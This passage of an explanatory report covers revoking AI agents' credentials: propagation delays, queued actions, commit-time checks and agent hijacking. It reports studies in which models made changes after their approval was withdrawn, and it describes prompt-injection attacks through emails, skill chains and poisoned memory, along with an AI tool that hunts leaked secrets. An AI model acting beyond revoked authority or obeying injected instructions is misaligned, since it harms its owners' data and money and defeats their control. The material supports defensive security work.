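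GitHub deletes credentials in batches, and a deletion in progress may also remove credentials that users created after it began. Administrators should wait until it finishes before issuing replacements.

### The work of managing them

The firm has to set up and track 24 separate credentials instead of eight shared ones. With 100 agents and 40 services, it would be 4,000 instead of 40. OAuth reduces the work because the host renews access tokens automatically, although someone still has to approve each connection. If the small firm used static keys and replaced them all by hand each quarter, it would make 96 replacements a year instead of 32, and after each one someone would have to update the programs that use the key.

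Keys that nobody tracks can remain exposed for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed credentials for 14 providers, including cloud and payment services. Many stayed online for months or years. Another survey, which Ganesan cites, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of the secrets still worked. Each additional static key is another that someone could publish by mistake or forget to revoke, though neither study shows that issuing more credentials causes more leaks.

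Ganesan proposes automating much of this work. Secure hardware would create a key for each pair of agent and service, and the service would register that key as a separately revocable credential. This design is the closest to the full proposal, but Ganesan has not yet built a complete version.

Surapani and colleagues warn that if registering an agent takes too much effort, employees will run agents without telling the organization, often with shared keys or their own access. After a leak, the service's records may show only a generic key, and the organization may not know which agents depend on that key.

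## What a revocation stops, and how quickly

A thief can use a stolen credential until the servers that accept it start refusing it. Before that happens, someone has to notice the leak, decide to revoke the credential and send a request to its issuer, and the change has to reach every server that checks it. Even then, jobs the thief started earlier may still run.

### From detection to the first refused request

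Suppose again that the company hosting the customer records has left the office assistant's token in a public log file. Noticing the leak may be the slowest step, because a thief's requests look like the assistant's. Detection can be much quicker if the token appears somewhere a scanner already searches. For example, GitHub checks each new commit (a saved change to a project's files) for text that looks like a credential from a participating company.

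One participant is Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, describes how Cloudflare made its tokens easier to recognize. New ones begin with a fixed prefix and end with a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest that help a scanner rule out lookalikes. If GitHub finds a Cloudflare token in a public repository, it alerts Cloudflare, which revokes the token automatically and emails the owner. If the repository is private, GitHub alerts the owner, who has to deal with the token.

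Automatic revocation doesn't wait for a person to decide. People take longer, partly because revoking a credential can break things. When the hosting company Railway warned customers in October 2026 that their Google Cloud keys might have been exposed, it advised them to replace the keys and check for unauthorized activity. Customers could also disable the service account, the identity their programs used, which would stop access at once but interrupt every program using the account, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026). Separate credentials should make this decision easier, since an owner who revokes one on suspicion interrupts only one assistant's access to one service.

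Some owners don't revoke stolen credentials at all. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Microsoft apparently didn't replace GitHub secrets that an attacker had stolen and used to publish malicious software. The same attacker then seems to have used those secrets again to compromise 73 repositories.

Once the owner decides to revoke a token, the host sends it to the authorization server in a standard OAuth revocation request (RFC 7009), and the server marks it as invalid. If the host sends the refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same approval, if it can. If the host sends only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and a thief who has it can get a new access token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that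 the request invalidates a named token at the authorization server. How soon other servers refuse that token depends on how each system passes on the change and where it checks tokens.

### Why a revoked token can still work

A service can check an access token in two ways. It can look the token up, often by asking the authorization server, and so learn whether it has been revoked. Or it can check a self-contained token, which contains its scope and expiry time and which the authorization server signs so that nobody can alter it without detection. The calendar service can check the signature and expiry time of such a token without contacting anyone.

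Self-contained tokens are faster to check and keep working if the authorization server is down. But revoking one doesn't change the thief's copy. Unless the calendar service receives notice of the revocation some other way, it will accept the token until it expires. Ioannidis's encrypted email addresses had the same weakness.

One solution is for the issuer to notify the services. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, does this with a feature called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, participating services can reject its existing tokens before they expire. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives services run by different companies a common format for security messages. An identity provider could use it to tell the payments service that a user's session had ended. Both companies have to support the framework and agree on which account a message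 refers to. A service that doesn't receive the messages will keep accepting self-contained tokens until they expire.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen credential:

**exposure window = detection time + decision time + propagation time**

Detection time runs from the theft until someone notices it, and propagation time runs from the revocation request until the last server refuses the credential. If the credential expires first, the exposure window ends then, unless the thief can renew the credential.

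Suppose the owner notices a theft after 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to decide, and the change takes one minute to spread. The total is 51 minutes, but the actual window depends on what the thief took:

| Stolen credential | Window if the owner notices | Window if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute access token with 10 minutes left | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Refresh token that yields 15-minute access tokens | Up to 66 minutes | Until the refresh token expires, or longer if the thief can renew it |
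| Permanent API key | 51 minutes | No limit |

The access token expires 41 minutes before the revocation would take effect. Revoking it would help only if the owner could complete all three steps within ten minutes.

With the refresh token, the thief can get a new access token just before the 51 minutes end. If that token is self-contained and the services receive no notice, it works for another 15 minutes. If the owner mistakenly revokes only an access token, the thief may be able to continue until the refresh token expires, which takes six months at GitHub.

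Replacing the refresh token at each use can reveal the theft without anyone monitoring for it. If the thief uses the assistant's refresh token and receives a new one, the authorization server can detect that two parties have held the old token when the assistant later presents it. The server can't determine which party is the thief, so it should revoke the current token and make the user sign in again. This can reveal the theft sooner, but only after both parties have tried to use the same token.

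A permanent key has no expiry date to limit the damage from a theft. If its owner takes three weeks to notice, the thief can use the key for those three weeks, plus the time it takes to decide to revoke it and to spread the revocation to the systems that accept it.

### Measured delays at cloud providers

A revocation usually propagates within seconds, but Google API keys are an exception. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials by the security firm Aikido. In each trial, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

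Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google's servers receive the change at different times, so a thief can keep trying until a request reaches a server that hasn't been updated. In a second experiment with five trials, the median success rate over the whole window was about 49% for machines in Google's American and European regions and 22% for a machine in Asia.

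During this time, Google told users in its console that a deleted key could no longer be used, and gave them no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it had finished. Google at first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 and treated it as a top-priority bug. Until Google fixes the delay, Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deletion and watching for use of the key during that time.

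Other credentials stopped working much sooner. The Entra figure below comes from a personal blog, *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*. The blog's tests of Amazon's and Google's systems gave results similar to those Leon reports.

| What the owner revoked | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of key for Google's Gemini models | 1 minute |
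| Google service account key | 5 seconds |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key | 4 seconds |
| Microsoft Entra user account | 14 seconds |

These are small tests from outside the companies, and delays may be longer at other times. Microsoft's documentation mentions delays of up to 15 minutes. But Google's credentials differ in how quickly they stop working, and its service account keys take only seconds, which suggests that Google's size doesn't explain the slowest result.

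Even a delay of a few seconds can matter if the credential is powerful. Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae showing that an AWS key could be used to create new credentials for four seconds after it was deleted. In the Entra test, the disabled account had administrator rights and re-enabled itself during the delay.

### How soon thieves use leaked secrets

AI agents have sped up the search for leaked secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework for AI-run security testing, to search GitHub for the secrets that OAuth applications use to identify themselves. In one case, an agent found such a secret, signed in as the application and began copying data from a store of keys and passwords. This took five minutes from the start of the search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents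 now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for managing leaked secrets, sponsored the Help Net Security article. The five minutes also don't include any time the secret was public before the search began. Still, five minutes is less than the shortest delay Aikido measured for Google API keys, so an agent that started a similar search just as the owner deleted such a key might still have time to use it.

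Many owners take far longer than that, and some of the keys that Demir and colleagues found had been online for months or years. Hutchings and colleagues cite GitGuardian's count of more than 28 million secrets published in public GitHub repositories in one year.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found. Almost all the benefit would come from faster detection and decisions, which can take months. Because "dying" counts, a Google API key deleted within the minute would meet the target even if some servers kept accepting it for another 15 minutes while the deletion propagated.

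### Jobs that outlast the credential

The exposure window covers new requests. A service may also hold requests that it has already accepted and will carry out later without checking the credential again. Suppose a thief uses the assistant's payments token on Monday to schedule a transfer for Friday. The payments service checks the token and stores the instruction. If the owner revokes the token on Tuesday, the service may still send the money on Friday, even though every server refuses the token within seconds of the revocation.

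An owner who wants to shut down a task can cancel it, stop the program running it and revoke its token. Zhu and Wang explain why success at all three doesn't prove that the task has lost its power to act:

| What the owner observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work it has already passed on may finish |
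| The program stops | That program is no longer running | Queued jobs and scheduled tasks may run elsewhere |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Services may carry out work they have already accepted |

For example, the assistant might reserve fifty cloud servers and queue a message to start them at midnight. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the assistant's token and confirms that its program has stopped. At midnight, a separate worker program reads the message and starts the servers using its own credential. The cancellation, revocation and shutdown all worked, but none of them removed the message from the queue.

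The owner could also shut down the worker program, but if it handles jobs for the firm's other assistants, those jobs would stop too, which is over-revocation. To avoid this, Zhu and Wang try to end everything that depends on one approval while preserving work that has another valid approval.

Their procedure starts by recording that the approval has ended, which prevents the issuer from granting new permissions under it. Each service that could still act on the approval then installs a barrier that rejects any later action relying on it, including actions already in a queue. Each service also reports which actions it accepted before the barrier went up and what happened to them. A job that a second, current approval also covers can continue only after the system has switched it to that approval.

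The system also has to account for messages in transit. One service might report that it has no messages waiting to go out, then send one a moment later. If the next service reports, just before that message arrives, that it has received nothing, both reports are correct but work remains. Zhu and Wang's procedure requires each message sent to have a matching record that another service accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

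The outcome is one of three verdicts: the approval can cause no further actions, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service doesn't respond, the evidence remains insufficient no matter how long the owner waits.

### Testing late actions

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local system with no outside services. In the most informative cases, a worker program scheduled an action, received a cancellation request from the controller, and confirmed the cancellation, but still submitted the action.

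With cancellation alone, the system accepted the late action in both cases. It also accepted the action in the one case where the controller had ended the approval but not installed a barrier. When the controller had done both, the system rejected the action in two out of two cases. It also rejected the action in one case where the system restarted after the barrier was installed, and in another where a program still had a record from before the approval ended.

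The barrier explains the difference in these comparisons, not the timing of the request, because the actions were scheduled before the controller intervened. The case without a barrier is the closest to revoking a token, because the controller prevented new permissions but did not stop work already accepted.

These tests show that the design works as intended on a small scale, but they don't measure how often real services carry out late actions. The researchers chose the 17 cases and specified the expected outcomes, and all 17 matched. They didn't test token revocation or stopping the program at real services, relying instead on counterexamples like the midnight queue. One possible exception is enough to show that the three observations don't amount to proof.

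### Checking permission at the moment of action

A service can also block an action after its approval is withdrawn by checking the approval again just as the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. An agent often reads an approval, prepares a change and submits it later. If the owner withdraws the approval before then, the service should refuse the change, even if the file or record it affects has not changed.

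The check and the change have to happen in a single step. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held support tickets. Rechecking both services shortly before the change caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn, but missed every approval withdrawn between the recheck and the change.

To see whether existing products have such problems, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't shown the user. Only the other five involved a change after the approval. In one, the product ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The case most like a revocation was one in which the product carried out a queued action even though the owner had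 since tightened the policy.

The advisories show that the problem occurs in real products but not how common it is, especially because 13 of the 17 concerned one product, OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five language models carried out 18 tasks on local services, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it remained valid. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a notice of the change or a tool it could use to check the current status. On the services with no commit-time check, the models made this many unauthorized changes:

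| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs, so its results cover only a selection of them.

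Without a signal, all five models usually went ahead. They could not have detected some changes in authorization, but they often missed ones they could have found with their ordinary reading tools. A notice nearly eliminated unauthorized changes by the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it, except GPT, which checked it after authorization changed in 34 of its 36 runs. Qwen failed 15 times with a notice, 12 of them because it submitted its change at the same time as the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

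Telling an agent about a revocation is useful, but the agent may already have acted by the time the notice arrives. It also works only if the agent cooperates, which an owner can't count on once the agent has been hijacked.

### Twelve revoked production writes

In another experiment, agents had a complete programming job. They had to fix a historical bug in a widely used software library, test the fix and publish it to "production", the version that users receive. The owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. The instructions said that if this happened, the agent should publish to a separate staging area, for which it had another approval.

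GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts with a publishing service that checked only whether the code repository was in the expected state. All 12 writes went through even though their approval had been revoked. The code passed its tests, so nothing about the result would have alerted the owner. In another 12 attempts, the service also checked the approval as it published, and it blocked every write. The agents then published to staging in 11 cases and stopped in one. In a comparison where the approval remained valid, the service allowed all 12 production writes.

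The 12 unauthorized writes are unsurprising, since the first service never checked the approval. The agents' behaviour after the refusals is more informative because it bears on the second test of containment. The revocation blocked production but did not stop the agents from using their other approval. Qwen and Gemma add little evidence here because they published in only 2 of their 32 attempts, and most of the others ended in errors.

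### What services would have to provide

An agent's owner can't add these protections alone. Zhu and Wang's procedure requires each service to:

- record which approval every queued job, scheduled task and reservation depends on;
- refuse those jobs once that approval has ended;
- report which actions it accepted before it began refusing them.

If even one relevant service can't do this, the owner can't confirm that the approval no longer has any effect. The owner may still be able to search that service for scheduled jobs and cancel them by hand, but has no proof that the search found them all.

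Commit-time authorization needs less coordination, since a single service can adopt it for its own actions. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that the design prevents unauthorized changes if every change passes through the check, the service's rules list every fact on which an approval depends, and a few other assumptions hold, such as that issuers are honest. The proof doesn't apply if, for example, a program can write to the database by another route.

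Revocation is harder to enforce when different companies hold the approval and the data, because the payments service can't freeze another company's approval while it sends the money. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a permit that covers one exact action, works once and expires quickly. But a permit already issued still works until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval.

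A shorter permit lifetime reduces that risk but causes more legitimate actions to fail. With sixteen programs working at once on separate records, about 96% of actions finished in time when permits lasted a tenth of a second, and nearly all did when permits lasted three tenths. The additional checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

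Neither remedy detects an attack. If a hijacked assistant requests a payment while its approval is still valid, a commit-time check lets the payment through unless the approval excludes it. The owner has to notice the hijack and withdraw the approval before Friday's transfer. If the money has already gone, neither remedy can bring it back, and the firm has to ask the bank or the recipient to return it.

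## When one agent holds many credentials

Cancelling an email alias works best when only one contact holds it. Each of the firm's credentials works at only one service, but the office assistant holds all eight. An attacker who gets control of the assistant or its files therefore gets all the access the firm had divided among the services.

### From one scope to all of them

Let S₁ be the scope of the first credential, S₂ the scope of the second, and so on to S₈. The attacker's reach depends on the kind of breach:

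- **service-side leak of credential k:** Sₖ
- **store theft or agent hijack:** S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₈

The symbol ∪ means that the attacker has everything in any of the scopes. If a service leaks the mail token, revoking that token leaves the attacker with nothing. But if the attacker stole the credential store or hijacked the agent, they still have the other seven scopes after the mail token is revoked.

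Installing one malicious package can lead to the theft of a whole store of credentials. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that planted hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. The malicious skills posed as trading, wallet and productivity tools, and could steal login details, browser data and whole keychains, the files where a computer keeps passwords.

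After such a theft, the firm has to revoke all eight of the office assistant's credentials. The other two assistants can keep their 16, provided they store them on other machines, because each assistant has its own credentials. Dividing the office assistant's access by service did not help, since one credential for all eight services would have contained the theft just as well and the firm would have had to revoke only that one.

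### Counting the routes out

A thief with copied credentials can read each service directly. Someone who hijacks the assistant has to work through it, and can steal the firm's data only if the assistant can both read private data and send it out.

Five of the eight services hold private data: mail, documents, chat, customer records and cloud hosting. Four can send data out: mail, chat, code hosting (by publishing a file) and payments (in the reference line of a transfer). A hijacker can take data from any of the five and send it through any of the four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 routes. Two of these, mail to mail and chat to chat, stay within one service. The other 18 exist because the same assistant holds credentials for both services.

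Revoking one credential removes some of these routes:

| Credentials revoked | Sources left | Exits left | Routes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Documents, customer records or cloud hosting (one of them) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Code hosting or payments (one of them) | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Mail | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mail and chat | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Mail, chat, code hosting and payments | 3 | 0 | 0 |

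Mail is both a source and an exit, so revoking its credential closes as many routes as any single revocation can, but 12 routes remain. To close them all, the owner has to revoke every exit or every source.

The count is probably too low. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that almost any tool able to make a web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image. A calendar that can invite outsiders can also carry data out, and it holds private appointments. Adding it to both lists gives 30 routes. The count also leaves out attacks that need no private data, such as ordering the assistant to pay a criminal, and revoking the mail credential does not stop those attacks.

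### When harmless tools combine badly

Studies of skills give some idea of how common such combinations are. Skills aren't credentials, but they accumulate in the same way, because an agent can use everything its installed skills permit.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked pairs of ClawHub skills against a list of ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. None of the 651 skills matched a forbidden combination on its own, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs matched at least one. After a human reviewer checked 200 of these matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks. With a further assumption, this works out at about 4% of all pairs. At that rate, an agent with eight randomly chosen skills, which form 28 pairs, would have about one risky pair on average.

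*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit such combinations. In one example, the first skill reads discussions on the code-hosting site GitLab and the second installs and runs software projects. Neither skill is malicious, but an attacker can post a public comment containing instructions, and an agent that reads it with the first skill may then use the second to run the attacker's program. The agent checks its permission to use each skill separately, but not its permission to use them in that sequence.

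Among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review, Li and colleagues found 612 dangerous chains. They ran the chains on three agent programs, each with three language models, and the attacks succeeded 79.2% of the time on average. They had already discarded chains that looked unworkable, so this rate doesn't apply to combinations in general. Another scanner, stricter than ClawHub's, rated every skill safe in only 13.7% of the chains.

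A dangerous combination of skills or credentials makes an attack possible, but whether a hijacked agent carries it out depends largely on the model. Wang and colleagues directly asked several models to download and run a suspicious program. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded and ran it in 36 of 39 trials and only downloaded it in the other three. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused.

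### Why no single credential looks compromised

When hidden text in an email made the office assistant send a contract to a stranger, the documents and mail services received only the kinds of request it makes every day. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that the same permission to read mail lets an agent summarize meeting notes or collect password-reset links. The permission stays in force after an attacker has corrupted the agent's plans.

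This leaves the owner with no obvious credential to revoke. Replacing the mail and documents credentials wouldn't help, because the host would give the assistant the new ones and the next malicious email could hijack it again. Anna can tell from a leaked alias which contact to suspect, but after a hijack, the services' records show activity by the firm's own assistant.

The attacker's instructions can also keep affecting the assistant after it loses access to the mailbox, because it has already read the message and may have saved part of it. Zhang and Jiang describe attacks on the agent AutoGPT in which false entries in its memory kept it working for the attacker in later sessions. Revoking the mail credential would not remove such an entry.

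Automatic filters have trouble with these attacks for a similar reason. Zhang and Jiang's filter stopped all 176 harmful tasks in a test of more obvious crimes such as hacking and harassment, but only four of AgentDojo's 27 injection attacks. They also added rules that check sequences of actions, which raised detection from 43.3% to 93.3% on 60 hijackings in a benchmark they had built themselves. The rules caught no additional attacks on AgentDojo, because those attacks used ordinary mail, calendar and payment tools and left none of the traces the rules were designed to detect.

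### How often prompt injection succeeds

The largest public measurement comes from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The security firm Gray Swan ran it with government institutes and several AI companies, and some of those companies' models were among the 13 tested. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the contestant write part of something the agent would read. To win, the contestant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal the action.

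The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts to hijack an agent, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, like the office assistant (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

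Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess. But the attempts also included many failed drafts, which a real attacker can discard before sending anything. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

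An attacker can also send more than one email. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, even with repeated attempts.

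Anthropic has published results for several later models. The Opus 4.6 figures and the Opus 4.8 coding figures below come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
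| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | not given |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | not given |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | not given | 2.0% after 15 |

In a browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 31% of the time before its safeguards (extra protections around the model) engaged. No browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 test scenarios.

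The tests differ too much to rank all the rows against each other, but the general test shows real progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through chat but failed more often when it came through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An office assistant gets most of its outside text through tools.

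The combined reach of an agent's credentials matters even when hijacks are rare. Suppose a criminal sends fifteen malicious emails to each of 1,000 firms, and the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 applies to their assistants. About 20 of the assistants would follow the malicious instructions, and each would have all its credentials available. A better model makes a hijack less likely, but issuing the credentials separately changes neither the likelihood nor the reach.

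### Suspending the whole agent

Suspending the assistant is the surest response to a hijack, but its user loses all eight services while it is suspended. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), advises being ready both to stop the running work and to revoke the credentials, since doing one does not accomplish the other.

The interruption may be short if the attacker only steered the assistant and never saw its credentials. The owner can then clear the session and any false memories and let the assistant use its accounts again. If the assistant could read its own credentials, it may have sent them to the attacker, as in the Slack AI case. The owner then has to treat the incident as a theft of the credential store and replace all eight credentials. A broker makes the shorter interruption more likely because it hides the credentials from the agent.

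Suspending the assistant also doesn't fix the weakness. The same email could hijack the assistant again when it resumes, unless the owner removes the message or changes what the assistant can do.

### Splitting the work among several agents

A firm can reduce the reach of a hijack in advance by giving each agent fewer credentials. The number of routes falls quickly if the firm separates sources from exits:

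| Arrangement of the eight credentials | Routes within each agent |
|---|---|
| One agent holds all eight | 20 |
| One holds calendar, documents, customer records and cloud hosting; another holds mail, chat, code hosting and payments | 0 and 8 |
| As above, but a third agent takes over code hosting and payments | 0, 4 and 0 |
| Eight agents hold one each | 1 for mail, 1 for chat, 0 for the rest |

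Using three agents reduces the worst case from 20 routes to four, so the firm gets most of the benefit without running eight agents. To also limit the damage if a credential store is stolen, it has to keep each agent's credentials in a separate place.

But office work often needs both a source of data and a way to send it out. To send a client a contract, the documents agent has to pass it to the mail agent, which reopens a route that splitting the credentials had closed. A hijacked mail agent could also ask for a different contract, and the documents agent would have to judge whether the request was genuine. Shi and colleagues warn that false or hostile results can spread from one agent to the next in this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also describes failures that arise from the interaction between agents. The firm can check what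 passes between its agents, which it can't do inside a single one, but somebody has to write and maintain those checks.

### Limiting what one session can combine

The third remedy keeps one agent but restricts what it can do at one time. Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

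- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers payments and deletions. An agent that needs all three properties must start a new session with an empty memory or have a person approve its actions.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. The owner could let it read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't deal with a new customer. It could work without private data, but then it would be nearly useless for managing an inbox. Or it could read everything but write only to trusted recipients unless a person approved the message. This would have blocked the theft of the contract, provided the person noticed the strange address. Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them,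 and that approval works badly for agents that run in the background, as Dots and Muse often do.

An agent can sometimes change modes partway through a task. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal documents. The change has to be one-way, because the agent may have picked up a malicious instruction on the web.

A company can also ban particular combinations of permissions. In a design from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that can read the company's database can't also send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the system removes the external permission. This prevents the agent from sending database contents out through those channels, regardless of the model's output. But some legitimate tasks need both kinds of access, such as looking up a newly discovered software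 flaw on the web and checking whether it affects the company's private code.

An owner has to know that an agent has a combination before banning it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a standard inventory of each agent's tools, credentials and required approvals. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They didn't attack the agents, so the results show which ones need review first but not which are unsafe.

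All these limits create extra work. OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push employees towards agents their company doesn't supervise. An employee who connects a private assistant to the firm's mail and documents recreates the combination the firm had banned.

### Partial service and clearer logs

After a hijack, separate credentials still let the owner keep part of the assistant running. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority to preserve useful work. In the example, the owner can close all 20 routes by revoking mail, chat, code hosting and payments, while the assistant continues to look up appointments, contracts and customer records. With a single credential, the owner would have to revoke access to all eight services or none.

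Keeping the assistant running after revoking some of its credentials is safe only if the rest can't be used to do harm. The assistant could still delete cloud servers or invite a stranger to a meeting. The owner should therefore make the remaining access read-only where the service allows it and revoke it elsewhere. Even a read-only assistant may give its user false answers if the attacker's instructions are still in its memory.

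Separate credentials also make it easier to tell from the services' logs which assistant did what. If all three assistants share a key, the documents service records that the key was used to open the contract, but not which assistant used it. With separate credentials, an investigator can see that the office assistant opened the contract at 10:02 and sent an attachment at 10:03. The owner can then suspend that assistant and leave the other two running.

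These entries don't record why the assistant sent the contract. To find out, the investigator needs the host's record of what the assistant had read, including the email with the hidden text. OpenAI recommends linking the two kinds of record so that each action can be traced to the task and person behind it. Dziemian and colleagues caution that such histories are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Separate credentials shorten the search because the investigator can start from one assistant's requests and work back to what it read just before them.

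## Copied data, discovered secrets and newly made credentials

The counts of an attacker's reach so far rest on the assumption that each credential opens one service and doesn't lead to others. But an attacker can keep access after a credential is revoked if another service holds a copy of the data, if the data contained other credentials, or if the revoked credential could create or reset others.

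### Copies in other services

Suppose an attacker hijacks the office assistant and makes it copy the customer list into a document that anyone with the link can open. The owner notices odd requests for customer records and revokes the credential the assistant used to read them. The link still works, so the attacker can keep opening the copy. The link is also a credential, since the documents service accepts it as proof of permission, but it isn't on the firm's list of 24 credentials.

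Copies also build up without an attacker. An assistant that prepares a sales report every Monday copies names and order totals from the customer records into a document, and may post a summary in chat. Someone who later steals the chat credential can read the customer data in that summary without the customer-records credential.

A copy in one of the firm's own services counts under the first test of containment, unlike data that an attacker has already downloaded, because the owner can still delete the copy or close the link. To find such copies, the owner needs a record of what the assistant wrote as well as what it read.

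Copying an email alias does much less harm than copying a customer list, which is useful by itself. If the shoe shop passed Anna's alias to a hundred advertisers, cancelling the alias would make every copy useless, because an alias is only good for sending mail through a server that follows her instructions.

### Credentials inside the data

An employee might paste the cloud-hosting key into a setup guide so that colleagues can find it. Anyone who reads the guide can then use the firm's servers. If a thief reads it with a stolen documents credential, revoking that credential stops the thief from reading the guide again, but the cloud-hosting key still works. Making the documents credential read-only wouldn't help, because the thief only needs to read the guide.

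*Microsoft AI Involuntarily Exposed a Secret* (Segura, 2023) describes a storage token that had been public on GitHub for nearly three years and gave access to 38 terabytes of Microsoft's private data, including further secrets. Revoking the token would not have stopped anyone who had already copied those secrets from using them. Thieves also search stolen data for such secrets, as they did after the 2025 Drift breach.

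An agent's own host can also hold secrets. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in how the coding agent Claude Code ran inside GitHub's automated workflows. Its file-reading tool could read the API key for Anthropic's models, and potentially other credentials, from the start-up settings of the program running it. Anthropic fixed the flaw by blocking access to the sensitive files. Many MCP servers keep their API keys in the same kind of settings.

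Anna's alias gives a spammer no data to search for other addresses.

### Resetting and creating credentials

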